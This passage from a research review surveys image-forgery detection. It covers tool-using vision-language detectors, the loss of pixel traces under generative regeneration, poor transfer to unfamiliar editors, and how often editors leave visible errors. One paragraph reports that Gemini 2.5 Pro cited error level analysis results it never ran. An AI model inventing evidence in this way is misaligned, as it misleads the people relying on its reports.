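An editor can inspect both maps and the crop, but ForgeryVCR provides no written explanation of how the model weighed them, even though written explanations are what first made language models attractive.

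### Two paths and 22 tools

*Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATAR, which keeps the written reasoning and has a much larger toolbox. At each turn the model can either magnify a suspicious region to look for errors in the scene or call one of 22 tools that look for forensic traces. The tools cover seven domains: compression, sensor noise, frequency statistics, structural inconsistencies, copy-move duplication, traces of AI generators, and anomalies in the features of a general vision model. The model can switch from one approach to the other when the first yields too little.

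With so many tools, choosing well is difficult. Tan and colleagues rate each tool on every training forgery with the formula

usefulness = AUC on the forged photo − AUC on the original photo

Both AUC values measure how well the tool's map picks out the region the forger changed. A tool that scores 0.90 on the forgery and 0.60 on the original has a usefulness of 0.30. A tool that scores 0.92 and 0.90 has a usefulness of only 0.02, because it responds to that region whether or not anyone has edited it.

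Early in reinforcement learning, the training software often silently replaces the model's choice of tool with a better one, then gradually stops. The finished model chose one of the three best tools 72.0 percent of the time, up from 41.8 percent before this stage. Its choices also suited the images. On the copy-move forgeries of COVERAGE, it used the copy-move tool for 42.8 percent of its calls. On Columbia, whose files had never been JPEGs, compression tools fell from 12.8 to 4.8 percent of calls.

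The table gives averages over six test sets unlike the training data, in percent:

| Version of ATAR | Detection F1 | Detection accuracy | Localization F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.5 | 74.6 | 56.4 |
| Without the 22 tools | 75.1 | 71.4 | 47.6 |
| With a tool chosen at random | 72.6 | 69.4 | 42.6 |

The tools improved localization more than detection, and using a badly chosen tool was worse than using no tool. Tan and colleagues explain that the model treats irrelevant bright spots as evidence.

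ATAR's ablations include no version without the magnifying path, so the path's contribution is unknown. ForgeryVCR provides partial evidence from a similar tool, cropping. Its accuracy fell from 82.6 to 77.0 percent without cropping. With cropping but no forensic maps, it fell to 69.8 percent, below the 75.6 percent of the model with no tools. Cropping apparently helped only when a forensic map had first indicated where to look.

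Tan and colleagues also had a language model check 200 explanations for invented evidence. It found some in 7.2 percent of ATAR's explanations for forgeries detected correctly, compared with 34.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general Google model from 2025. Gemini had no forensic tools, yet its explanations included results from error level analysis. When the researchers removed the reward for sound reasoning, ATAR's rate rose to 21.6 percent but its detection F1 fell by only 0.6 points, so detection scores would hardly have revealed the problem. The model that judged these explanations had also graded ATAR during training, which may make ATAR look better than it is, though the model's scores agreed fairly well with those of three people on a sample of 50.

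### Writing code, or correcting a first guess

*Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ForenAgent, which can write short Python programs to crop a photo or strengthen its contrast. The programs run in isolation, and the model can revise them after receiving the output. It can also use twelve forensic tools as ready-made commands. The training rewards favour running a forensic tool on the whole image, then cropping the image and running another tool on the crop.

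Its worked examples avoid one weakness of earlier training texts. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, investigated each image and gave a verdict. The researchers kept only the cases where the verdict was correct and, for edited photos, where the model also named the forged object. Some of the remaining answers may still be lucky guesses with poor reasoning.

In the same study, tools raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, a model without forensic training, from 51.4 to 64.7 percent on FABench, a test with equal numbers of authentic, edited and fully synthetic images. The share of edited photos it recognised rose from 13.0 to 65.7 percent. But the share of authentic photos it recognised fell from 95.9 to 70.4 percent, which would mean many more false alarms in a newsroom.

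In *Propose and Rectify*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) leave the language model no choice of tools. Four trace filters run on every image. The language model makes a first guess in the form of two lists of numbers, one for the verdict and one for the location, much as SIDA does. A separate module then corrects both lists using the filters' output, and the first guess influences how much weight each filter gets. Because the two kinds of evidence enter through separate modules, the researchers could remove either one. The table gives averages over ten test sets, in percent:

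| Version | Detection accuracy | Detection F1 | Localization F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.7 | 80.9 | 42.3 |
| Without correction by traces | 60.0 | 67.6 | 30.1 |
| Without the language model's first guess | 59.2 | 71.4 | 36.7 |

Removing either component lowered detection accuracy by about 12 points, while localization depended more on the traces. This is the clearest evidence that the components complement each other, but it doesn't prove that the language model contributed knowledge of scenes. The model had trained on forged photos, so it may have learned to recognise some traces too. Removing it also took away a large part of the network.

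### Repairing the model's own vision

Some researchers would rather teach the model to perceive traces itself. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model with access to an outside detector may simply copy the detector's verdict. This objection applies more to Noiseprint++, whose map can look almost like a finished outline of the altered region, than to error level analysis, which produces no verdict.

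The Forensic-Chat system is trained in two stages. The first stage trains only the vision encoder, using photos paired with copies that have passed through an autoencoder, the part of many image generators that compresses and rebuilds a picture. Each copy shows the same scene as its photo, so only pixel traces distinguish the two. The second stage trains only the language model, using conversations that compare what a picture shows with a rule of common sense.

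On WildRF, a collection of real and generated images from social media, accuracy was 61.6 percent with the first stage alone and 81.1 percent with both stages. Lin and colleagues conclude that perceiving traces isn't enough once compression has damaged them. However, the improvement may not be due entirely to common-sense reasoning, because the second stage also introduced fully generated images, which the first had not included.

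Largely the same team explains why it is hard to add traces to a language model. In *Deep Residual Injection for Full-Spectrum Forensic Signal Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) retrained all of a language model's parameters on traces. Its score on BLINK, a general test of visual understanding, fell from 54.8 to 3.7 percent. Random guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required format.

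They found that the model's early and middle layers build up its understanding of the scene. Their system, Deep-VRM, therefore leaves the first 15 layers unchanged. A second copy of the vision encoder learns to detect traces, and its output joins the image features just before layer 16:

new image features = 0.5 × features from layer 15 + 0.5 × trace features

This design reached 93.0 percent accuracy across four collections, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the same images reached 72.0 percent. Most of the gain seems to come from the extra encoder, because supplying its features at the input instead still gave 89.3 percent. Supplying them later made a bigger difference on WildRF, where it raised accuracy from 79.9 to 89.5 percent.

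Both systems classify whole images as real or generated, and their scores can't be compared with those of ForgeryVCR or ATAR. In a fully generated picture, every region can carry the generator's traces. The man in the street photo may cover only 1 percent of the pixels, and a system that summarises the whole picture could miss him.

### Tools, knowledge or extra training

Three of the tool-using studies also tested a trained model without tools. This makes it possible to separate the effect of tools from that of training, at least roughly. The table gives detection accuracy in percent:

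| System | Base model before training | Trained, without tools | Trained, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeryVCR, eight sets | 66.0 | 75.6 | 82.6 |
| ATAR, six sets | 58.1 | 71.4 | 74.6 |
| ForenAgent, FABench | – | 79.7 | 89.5 |

Training accounts for 9.6 of the 16.6 points that ForgeryVCR gained and 13.3 of the 16.5 that ATAR gained. Tools added between 3 and 10 points in the three studies. ForenAgent also outperformed the trained model without tools on SID-Set's test images, scoring 83.1 percent compared with 72.9 percent.

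Even these differences may not be due to tools alone. ForgeryVCR was trained on thousands of worked examples that the tool-free model never received. Its paper also reports identical results for the tool-free model under two conflicting descriptions of its training. In one, the language model was frozen, which would have held the score down, and in the other it was fully trained.

The contribution of world knowledge is harder to isolate. None of these comparisons removes what a model knows about coats, seasons or streets while leaving the rest of the model intact. A test could use forgeries matched for the strength of their traces, in which only half of the added people suit the scene. If world knowledge helps, a tool-using model should detect more of the people who don't suit the scene.

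### Conflicting and blank maps

Using more tools doesn't always produce better evidence. When ForgeryVCR had to run all its tools in arbitrary order, its accuracy was 75.5 percent, no better than without tools. Running them in order of usefulness gave 79.3 percent, and letting the model choose gave 82.6 percent. The system learns from examples how to weigh a bright noise map against an unremarkable compression map, and with no explicit rule, an editor can't check how it does so. ATAR is at least rewarded in part for acknowledging contradictions in its written answer.

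Processing can also erase the traces a tool needs. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to their test photos, Noiseprint++ soon produced a uniform grey map, yet ForgeryVCR's accuracy stayed above 70 percent at the strongest noise level. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on clues in the scene, such as inconsistent lighting. This is possible, but they didn't test it by removing those clues. Weak traces also make ForgeryVCR's outlines less precise. In a photo where someone had erased the text from a sign, it marked the whole sign and reached an IoU of 36 percent.

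The tests may also overstate how often the tools have a signal to detect. When an editor altered more of a FABench photo than the target region, the researchers pasted only that region back into the original. This leaves authentic pixels around the edit, and most of the tools look for the contrast between the two. Elsewhere, a uniform map could mean either that the photo is authentic or that full regeneration has left no original pixels for comparison.

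## Whether pixel traces survive generative editing

Full regeneration leaves no original pixels because of how most image generators process a photo. As *DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes, an encoder first compresses the whole photo into a latent code, a much smaller grid of numbers. In Stable Diffusion 2, a 512 × 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values, and its latent code has 16,384 numbers. The generator rewrites the part of the code where the man should appear. A decoder then computes every pixel from the code, including those of the pavement.

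Such a small code cannot preserve the camera's fine traces. If a sensor element reads 101 instead of 100, compression into the code loses the difference, and the decoder generates new fine texture for the pavement. The gaps in the JPEG coefficients disappear too, because the pavement's new coefficients are no longer multiples of the old quantization step. If the software then saves the result as a JPEG, the man and the pavement go through their first JPEG compression together.

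Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos found that, with all three generators they tried, re-decoding an unedited patch removed much of its finest detail and made it more like the generated patches. The whole street now comes from one decoder, and the only difference left is that the code for the pavement came from a real photo, while the code for the man came from the generator.

### Pasted and regenerated versions of the same edit

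*TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) tested eight localizers on edits from Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and Adobe Firefly. None had an F1 above 20 percent on the fully regenerated images. In 2026, Mareen and colleagues extended the dataset to 271,788 edits of 3,124 photos and added three versions of the FLUX generator. Where they could, they saved two versions of each edit, one pasted back into the original photo and one fully regenerated.

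Most edits replace an object with another of the same kind, such as one cat with another. Others fill a randomly placed rectangle, which may cover part of a wall or half a face. The table gives the average F1, in percent, of three localizers that were not trained on these images. MMFusion, like TruFor, combines the colour image with forensic signals.

| Localizer | Objects, pasted | Objects, regenerated | Rectangles, pasted | Rectangles, regenerated |
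|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 87 | 4 | 92 | 1 |
| TruFor | 77 | 22 | 72 | 8 |
| MMFusion | 68 | 20 | 59 | 6 |

The pasted and regenerated averages cover slightly different generators, but the drop is just as steep for a single generator. On object edits by Stable Diffusion 2, CAT-Net fell from 89 to 4 percent and TruFor from 83 to 19. Regeneration leaves CAT-Net with the least evidence because it looks for differences in compression history.

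Even TruFor's remaining 22 percent may have little to do with pixel traces. A localizer that finds no trace may still mark the most prominent object in the picture, which is often correct in a dataset where most edits replace objects. TruFor scored only 8 percent on the regenerated rectangles. Rectangles aren't inherently harder to find, since CAT-Net did better on them than on objects when the edits were pasted.

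Pasting the edit back into the original protects the traces only until someone processes the file again, even if they aren't trying to hide the forgery. In the 2024 tests, saving the pasted Stable Diffusion 2 edits as JPEGs of quality 80 lowered TruFor's F1 from 83 to 32 percent and CAT-Net's from 87 to 5 percent. Saving them as WebP at the same quality setting lowered TruFor's to 24 percent. Generative super-resolution, which people also use to sharpen ordinary photos, severely weakens the traces too, while conventional resizing does much less damage.

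### Fine-tuning on regenerated images

Regeneration may leave detectable traces even where existing localizers score low, because those localizers were trained to find other traces. Mareen and colleagues fine-tuned TruFor on regenerated images from all the generators that produce them, which raised its average F1 to 72 percent on objects and 78 percent on rectangles. The decoder evidently leaves some differences between invented and re-decoded pixels, at least for generators used in the fine-tuning.

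The gain transferred poorly to other generators. The table gives the IoU of TruFor, in percent, on regenerated object edits, before any fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on FLUX's object edits alone:

| Generator of the test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell | 25 | 83 |
| FLUX dev | 18 | 79 |
| FLUX Fill | 10 | 70 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 12 | 14 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 13 | 7 |

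TruFor did worse on Stable Diffusion 2 after training than before. A newsroom seldom knows which generator a forger used, so results for generators familiar to the detector are the best case.

Fine-tuning can also teach a localizer to look for objects. When TruFor was trained only on object edits, its F1 averaged 65 percent on edited objects and 50 percent on edited rectangles. In one example, the generator redrew a tennis racket, and a version of TruFor trained on Stable Diffusion 2 marked the racket correctly. In a second version of the photo, the generator instead redrew a rectangle in the background, visibly changing a sign. TruFor still marked the racket, which was now unedited, although its training set contained no edited rackets.

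This bias varied by generator. On Stable Diffusion XL, the model trained only on objects scored 61 and 62 percent on the two kinds of region. On Stable Diffusion 2, whose edits were the hardest to localize, it scored 50 percent on objects and 23 percent on rectangles. The localizer apparently relies on objects most where the trace is faintest, much as face detectors fall back on semantic cues. Training on both kinds of region largely removed the gap, so the bias comes partly from the training data. A test set that contains only edited objects would not reveal this bias.

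Better generators don't necessarily leave weaker local traces. After training on all the data, TruFor reached 87 percent on object edits by FLUX schnell but only 49 percent on those by Stable Diffusion 2, an older model. Mareen and colleagues found no explanation for this in measures of image quality.

### Learning a generator's fingerprint

Supporters of pixel traces can reply that these localizers were built to detect the wrong trace. Camera noise may be gone, but the pixels the generator creates could carry their own fingerprint. That fingerprint is hard to separate from the marks the decoder leaves across the whole image.

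Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos trained a small network called DiffusionPrint to do this. It turns a patch of 64 × 64 pixels into a list of numbers and learns from three kinds of comparison:

1. It should give similar numbers to a patch of a real photo and to the same patch after a generator has re-decoded it. This teaches it to ignore the decoder.
2. It should also give similar numbers to a patch of a generated picture and to the same patch after the same generator has redrawn it. Patches this small usually look alike before and after, so the network can concentrate on the generator's trace instead of differences in content.
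3. Real and generated patches should get dissimilar numbers, even if they look alike.

The training minimizes

loss = −log( e^(p/τ) / (e^(p/τ) + Σ e^(n/τ)) )

where p is the similarity between a patch and its partner, each n is its similarity to a patch of the opposite kind, and τ is 0.07. Suppose p is 0.8 and there is only one opposite patch, with a similarity of 0.7. The loss is then about 0.21. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.003. In practice the sum runs over the 512 opposite patches that most resemble the one in question, which forces the network to learn the hardest distinctions.

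DiffusionPrint can replace Noiseprint++, the noise pattern inside TruFor. After fine-tuning on the same regenerated object edits, average F1 rose from 65 to 73 percent on objects and from 50 to 66 percent on rectangles. The larger gain on rectangles suggests that with a better trace, the detector has less need to guess at objects. Some bias toward objects remained, since the new version still sometimes marked a prominent untouched object. The gain on Stable Diffusion 2 was only two to three points.

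The claim that the fingerprint works on unknown generators has weaker support. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos also trained DiffusionPrint without any FLUX images, and TruFor still did better with this version than with Noiseprint++ on most FLUX edits. But they had fine-tuned TruFor on FLUX images, so the complete system had been trained partly on that generator's images. In another test, a simple classifier used DiffusionPrint's output to separate real from generated patches with 88 percent accuracy. The generated patches came from 25 generators, 22 of them new to DiffusionPrint, but the classifier had trained on examples from all 25.

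*DinoLizer* (Doi, Itier and colleagues, 2025) deals with the decoder's marks by changing the training labels. A localizer usually learns two classes, edited and unedited. In a regenerated street, the edited man and the unedited pavement both carry the decoder's marks, so the network trains on the same marks labelled "edited" in one place and "unedited" in another. DinoLizer instead uses three classes of pixels: camera, re-decoded and invented.

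Over nine test sets, the third class raised average IoU from 51 to 55 percent in the best version of the system and from 40 to 49 percent in a simpler version. Regenerated images are still harder, however. On FOSSIL, a dataset that Doi and colleagues built with seven generators, DinoLizer's IoU was 66 percent on images with their original background and 45 percent on regenerated ones. TruFor's was 63 and 11 percent, but it had not been trained on regenerated images. DinoLizer's 45 percent is more encouraging because its training did not include some of FOSSIL's generators. On another regenerated set, SAGI-FR, DinoLizer reached only 29 percent.

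The localizer in *DINO-FIL* (October 2026) scores higher with features from a general-purpose image encoder and no special fingerprint. Its IoU averaged 71 percent over five inpainting collections, or about 67 percent without the one that supplied its training images. It marked no pixels in 97 percent of 9,081 authentic photos. The same model averaged only 60 percent IoU on images at 512 instead of 1,024 pixels a side, so fine detail seems to matter even for an encoder that also captures meaning.

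DINO-FIL's scores combine pasted and regenerated edits, so they don't show how well it handles full regeneration. Its false-alarm test used authentic photos taken straight from ordinary photo collections. A photo that had only been sharpened with a generative model would be a harder test.

### Detecting the output of one editor

A detector that only judges the whole image doesn't need a contrast between edited and unedited regions, because the generator's marks may be present everywhere. Mareen and colleagues tested 17 synthetic-image detectors on regenerated edits. Eleven had an AUC above 80 percent on at least one of the two Stable Diffusion models, but only four stayed above 80 percent on all the FLUX images. None of the 17 can mark the edited region.

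*Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to instruction-based editors. It matches edits by Google's Nano-Banana editor with authentic photos of similar size and compression. The main test set has 1,950 authentic photos and 1,950 edits of 13 types, such as adding an object or changing a person's age.

No released detector had an AUC above 58.0 percent on this set. SIDA did best, while TruFor scored 47.3 and FakeShield 48.8. General vision-language models did no better. Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned three trace localizers on 10,000 Nano-Banana edits and the original photos. TruFor reached 99.1 percent, MVSS-Net 100.0 and PIM, a more recent localizer, 98.7. The results were nearly the same on three types of edit left out of the training, such as changes of facial expression.

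That looks like a solved problem until the editor changes. Nguyen and colleagues took 390 other photos with Nano-Banana's edits and had a second editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, carry out the same instructions. They also tested the detectors on a separate set of edits by DALL-E 2. The table gives AUC in percent:

| Detector | Nano-Banana | Qwen-Image-Edit | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor, fine-tuned | 94.1 | 41.2 | 47.4 |
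| MVSS-Net, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| PIM, fine-tuned | 93.2 | 70.3 | 54.6 |
| Best released detector for each editor | 57.6 | 61.1 | 66.4 |

TruFor's 41.2 percent is below chance, so it tended to score authentic photos higher than edited ones. Its usual threshold would not help either, because the three fine-tuned localizers flagged between 2 and 43 percent of the Qwen edits. On 4,893 edits by 18 more editors, their overall AUC ranged from 44.8 to 59.6 percent.

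More training data from one editor doesn't solve the problem of detecting edits from others. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small vision-language model to give a verdict and draw boxes. When they trained it on five times as many Nano-Banana edits, its AUC rose from 93.1 to 96.6 percent on the main test set and from 66.9 to 72.1 percent on Qwen-Image-Edit, but fell from 48.0 to 43.9 percent on DALL-E 2.

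### An edit undone

Nguyen and colleagues then designed a test to find out what the fine-tuned detectors respond to. They took 630 edits and made several versions of each, all resized and compressed in the same way. For the street photo, the versions would be:

- The finished edit, in which the editor has added the man and regenerated the street.
- The edit undone, in which the regenerated street remains but the region with the man comes from the original photo. The man is gone.
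- The patch alone, in which the region with the man is pasted into the original photo. The rest of the street is untouched.
- A control, in which the same region comes from a copy of the original that has gone through the edit's resizing and compression. This shows whether the detectors react to the seam.

The table shows how well each detector separated these versions from the original photo, as AUC in percent:

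| Version | TruFor | MVSS-Net | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished edit | 96.4 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| Edit undone | 82.4 | 98.5 | 69.9 |
| Patch alone | 71.9 | 92.1 | 63.8 |
| Control | 49.0 | 50.7 | 53.2 |

All three detectors found the undone edit, which shows nothing false, more easily than the patch that contains the whole forgery. The control stayed close to 50 percent, so the seam doesn't explain the difference. The detectors respond mainly to a trace that Nano-Banana leaves over the whole image. It leaves this trace whatever the user asks for, which also explains why the detectors did so well on new types of edit.

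The difference between 82.4 and 71.9 percent is partly due to area. In a larger sample of the edits, the changed region covered about 21 percent of the picture on average, so undoing an edit usually leaves many more of the editor's pixels than pasting the patch into the original. The detectors may still use the edited region, but the high score for the undone edit shows that they don't need it.

Some local contrast between edited and unchanged areas remains even here. In that sample, the fine-tuned TruFor marked 56 percent of the pixels inside the edited region and 17 percent of the unchanged pixels far from it, while the released TruFor marked 7 to 10 percent everywhere. But the fine-tuned model's outlines were rough, with an average IoU of 31 percent on the main test set, and they depend on the same training with one editor.

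Nguyen and colleagues tried to train the vision-language model to ignore the whole-image trace. They added 3,000 pairs of finished and undone edits and labelled the undone ones as authentic. The model's AUC for separating undone edits from original photos fell only from 69.9 to 69.1 percent. They trained the model this way only once and didn't try the method on the trace localizers. More pairs, or pairs from several editors, might have had more effect.

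### A possible watermark

The whole-image trace may come from SynthID, an invisible watermark Google adds to Nano-Banana's pictures, rather than from regeneration. Fine-tuned detectors could have learned to recognise the watermark, in which case they would fail on editors that don't use it.

Google designed SynthID to survive ordinary processing, so Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the trace also survives it. They shrank the images to half their width and height and repeated the comparison between undone edits and originals. TruFor fell from 82.4 to 57.3 percent, and the vision-language model from 69.9 to 57.6. Both probably rely on a fine texture that shrinking removes. MVSS-Net stayed at about 98 percent, and still reached 91.4 percent at a quarter of the original width and height.

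MVSS-Net may therefore have learned the watermark. It was also the only fine-tuned detector to do well on Nano Banana Pro, a later Google editor, with an AUC of 84.6 percent. On the other 17 additional editors, it scored between 50.4 and 65.1 percent. But the two Google editors share a model family as well as a watermark, so either could explain the result. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't read the watermark and left the question open.

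A detector of Google's watermark would still be useful to a newsroom, but it would provide little evidence about whether generation itself leaves traces, because a company can remove its watermark or never add one. The fingerprint studies are better evidence that generation leaves local traces, because they had to separate invented pixels from re-decoded pixels in the same picture.

### From a trace to a harmful change

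Full regeneration mostly destroys the contrast between an edited region and camera pixels. It leaves a faint contrast between newly generated pixels and those re-decoded from the original image, and a stronger trace over the whole image. Detectors can learn both from examples of a known generator, but the published methods lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar generators.

Neither trace shows whether an edit matters. If one person asks Nano-Banana to brighten the street and another asks it to add the man, both pictures carry the editor's trace. A local trace would show where the edit was made, but it looks the same whether the generator invented a man or cleaned a stain from the pavement. The problem is worse with full regeneration than with pasted edits, because even a harmless request leaves a trace across the entire photo, and a forger can claim to have used the editor only to improve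 the colours.

A better test would compare edited pictures with pictures that the editor had regenerated without changing anything. Both would carry the whole-image trace, so a detector that recognises only the editor would have an AUC of 50 percent. Nguyen and colleagues instead compared each version with the original photo. Their undone edits can't fully replace this test, because a detector could spot the restored region from its lack of the trace.

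The test would also need several editors, with some kept out of training, and copies with and without watermarks. The edits should cover random regions as well as objects. If a detector could tell edited pictures from unchanged ones when the editor was unfamiliar, and mark the right region in both kinds of edit, useful local traces would have survived. If it succeeded on familiar editors but scored near 50 percent on unfamiliar ones, it would have learned to detect particular editors rather than editing in general.

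## Whether edited images still contain visible errors

A detector that examines the scene can still work on a fully regenerated photo if the editor made a visible mistake. It is hard to establish how often editors make such mistakes, or whether newer editors make them less often. Most available counts cover fully generated pictures or photos chosen to be difficult, or come from language models that had already been told what changed.

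### Five kinds of error in generated pictures

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, sorted visible errors into five kinds. They made more than 3,000 pictures of people with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450 that didn't look artificial at first glance. They put these on a public website with 149 authentic photos. About 37,600 visitors judged which pictures were real during the main phase, in the first half of 2024.

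The researchers then searched for errors in 218 of the harder generated pictures, those that visitors had recognised less than 80 percent of the time. Visitors could also explain their suspicions in a comment, and a language model sorted the comments by theme. A picture or comment can fall under several kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Share of the 218 pictures | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
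| Function | A guitar with slack strings | 59% | 21% |
| Anatomy | A hand with a missing finger | 51% | 61% |
| Style | Waxy skin, lighting like a film still | 39% | 30% |
| Physics | Shadows that fall in different directions | 9% | 15% |
| Social and cultural fit | Swimsuits at a funeral | 6% | 4% |

The last two columns cover different sets of pictures, so only large differences between them are informative. Visitors mostly mentioned bodies, while the researchers most often found objects that couldn't work as built.

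The figure for physics may be low partly because the researchers judged by eye, without drawn lines like Farid's or a classifier that receives only geometry, and could have missed wrong shadows. People do better in simple scenes when they know what to look for. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, three people checked computer-rendered scenes for planted physics errors. Their macro-F1 was 96 percent for deciding whether a scene contained an error and 82 percent for naming it.

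On average, visitors to the website correctly identified 76 percent of the generated pictures and 74 percent of the authentic photos. These averages exclude 68 generated pictures that more than 90 percent of visitors recognised as generated. Accuracy on generated pictures rose with viewing time, from 72 percent after one second to 82 percent after twenty. Even with unlimited time, visitors did worse than chance on 17 percent of the generated pictures.

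### Physical effects in edited photos

An edited photo has fewer places for an error than a generated one, but anything the editor adds has to match a real scene. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo et al., 2025) tests whether editors get the physical consequences of an edit right. For example, removing a vase should also remove its shadow and reflection.

The benchmark has 900 photos, each with an instruction that has such consequences. Annotators marked where the consequences should appear, and GPT-5 wrote four or five yes-or-no questions per photo, which people then reviewed. For the street photo, a question might be whether the man's shadow falls the same way as those of the lamp posts. A language model answers the questions from the edited picture, and the editor's score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. The table gives scores for two successive editors from Google and two from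 OpenAI, in percent:

| Effect | Nano Banana | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-1 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows and the path of light | 60.3 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| Light from added or changed lamps | 59.3 | 70.6 | 66.0 | 73.2 |
| Reflection | 65.9 | 70.3 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| Refraction | 54.0 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| Deformation | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.7 | 65.5 |
| Cause and effect, including support | 55.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 | 58.5 |
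| Change of season, weather or time of day | 60.6 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 74.4 |
| Local change of state, such as melting | 59.9 | 70.3 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Overall | 59.9 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 67.1 |

Each company's later editor scored about six points higher overall than its earlier one. Scores for local changes of state rose by more than ten points, but scores for shadows rose by only 0.2 and 1.7 points. The small gain on shadows matters for detection because shadow errors are among the few that an analyst can check geometrically.

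These scores don't determine how many pictures contain an error. Suppose every picture had four questions and an editor scored 67 percent. If the wrong answers were spread at random, about 80 percent of the pictures (1 − 0.67⁴) would contain at least one error. If they were concentrated in the same pictures, the share could be as low as 33 percent.

Several features of the test also exaggerate how often a detector would find errors. Pu and colleagues preferred photos with strong physical cues, such as mirrors and directional light. The language model answering the questions also receives the instruction and the relevant region, which a newsroom wouldn't have. The test included no authentic photos as a control, so nobody knows how many errors the model would report in a correct picture.

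### Evidence from 2026

Wojciechowicz, Łubniewska and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, come closer to counting flawed images. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, to insert products such as sofas and cosmetics into background photos. Two people independently labelled the errors in 1,269 resulting images, and a third resolved their disagreements.

They found at least one error in 81 percent of the pictures, but many of these errors wouldn't help a detector. In one picture, for example, a chair had become a rocking chair, which a viewer couldn't know without the reference photo. A viewer could see errors of lighting, shadow, perspective or scale in the finished picture alone, and there were 330 of these, or about one for every four pictures. Some distorted products may also have been noticeable without the reference photo. The task is similar to adding a man to a street,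 so a quarter is a reasonable rough estimate of how often a 2025 editor's first attempt would contain a visible error.

Newer editors probably make fewer visible errors. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing systems in October 2026 on 1,000 tasks that require working out what the result should be. The best, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, solved 56.6 percent. An edit counted as solved only if it got full marks for reasoning, for preserving the rest of the picture and for plausibility, so a failed edit could still look natural. The paper reports that recent models do well on plausibility and fail mainly on reasoning. However, a low-cost language model judged plausibility, and it may have overlooked small errors of light or perspective.

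*PhysEditBench* (2026) offers indirect support. It tests whether editors can turn a photo of a room into maps of its depth and materials. GPT-Image-2.0 mapped depth, base colour, roughness and metallic surfaces better than GPT-Image-1.5, so it seems to capture more of a scene's physical structure. But specialised programs were still better at depth and base colour, and some maps that looked right were inaccurate.

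Open editors are also improving. *From Statics to Dynamics* (2026) reports PICABench results for PhysicEdit, an open editor trained for physical realism. PhysicEdit scored 64.9 percent both overall and on shadows, and it slightly outscored GPT-Image-1.5 on shadows.

Some edited images still contain obvious errors. In an example from *DOMINO* (Sung, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an open editor removed one of the two stacks of cups supporting a board, but the board stayed exactly where it was. The paper's November 2026 comparison covers eleven systems but none of the leading commercial editors, so it is weak evidence about what a well-equipped forger can do.

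### Edits with nothing to see

Suppose someone replaces a cat on a sofa with another cat of the same size. The new cat has four legs, looks natural on the sofa and casts a soft shadow in the right place. The edited picture contains no visible error, even though the cat it shows was never there.

Consistent edits can be harmful too. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, an editor changed a trail sign from a notice of closure because of bears to a warning of fire danger. Both signs are plausible on a trail. Removing something can leave even less evidence of the edit. In another of their examples, the editor erased a speedboat and its wake from a lake.

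Nguyen and colleagues used two language models to label 253 of the 1,950 edits in their main test set (13 percent) as leaving no visible evidence. The first model was given the original photo, the edited version and the instruction, and wrote claims about what looked edited or consistent. The second was given only the edited version and rejected claims it couldn't confirm. An edit received the label if all the remaining claims described things that looked consistent.

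The true share of edits without visible evidence is probably higher, because a model given the answer tends to find something to mention. For the removed speedboat, it cited the uniform surface of the water and a band at the top edge of the image, so that edit counted as having visible evidence. When people reviewed 200 of the explanations, they rated only 19 percent fully acceptable and 18 percent unacceptable, mostly because of overly specific claims about texture, light, perspective or edges.

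Visible evidence also includes more than scene errors. Texture was the most common subject in the explanations used for training, with 13,784 claims, compared with 6,038 about shadows and 3,106 about anatomy. Water that looks too smooth may be suspicious, but it doesn't contradict anything in the scene. The share of edits with a true scene error must therefore be lower than the 87 percent that were not given the label.

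### Choosing the best of many versions

Published error rates are usually measured on an editor's unselected outputs. A forger may post the first result, but a careful one can generate twenty versions and keep the best, so average rates overstate how many errors a detector will find in the careful forger's images.

Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of hand-picking pictures. They took 39 of their hand-picked pictures, covering the whole range of difficulty, and generated at least 11 new versions from each one's prompt without discarding any. The hand-picked pictures were harder to recognise as generated than 84 percent of the 482 new ones. For 21 of the 39 prompts, however, the best new version was at least as convincing as the hand-picked picture, so a dozen attempts can be enough if the forger chooses well.

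Selecting the best of several versions could remove many visible errors. If each version had a 26 percent chance of a visible error, independently of the others, the chance that all five versions had one would be 0.26⁵, or about 0.1 percent. In practice the chance is higher, because some requests are difficult every time. One of the harder prompts described an astronaut in a family portrait with her husband and two toddlers, and its new versions were also easy to recognise.

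A forger who selects edited images by eye also has to notice the errors. They will reject a six-fingered hand but may keep a shadow that is 20 degrees off. Selection should therefore remove obvious errors first and leave those that only measurement reveals.

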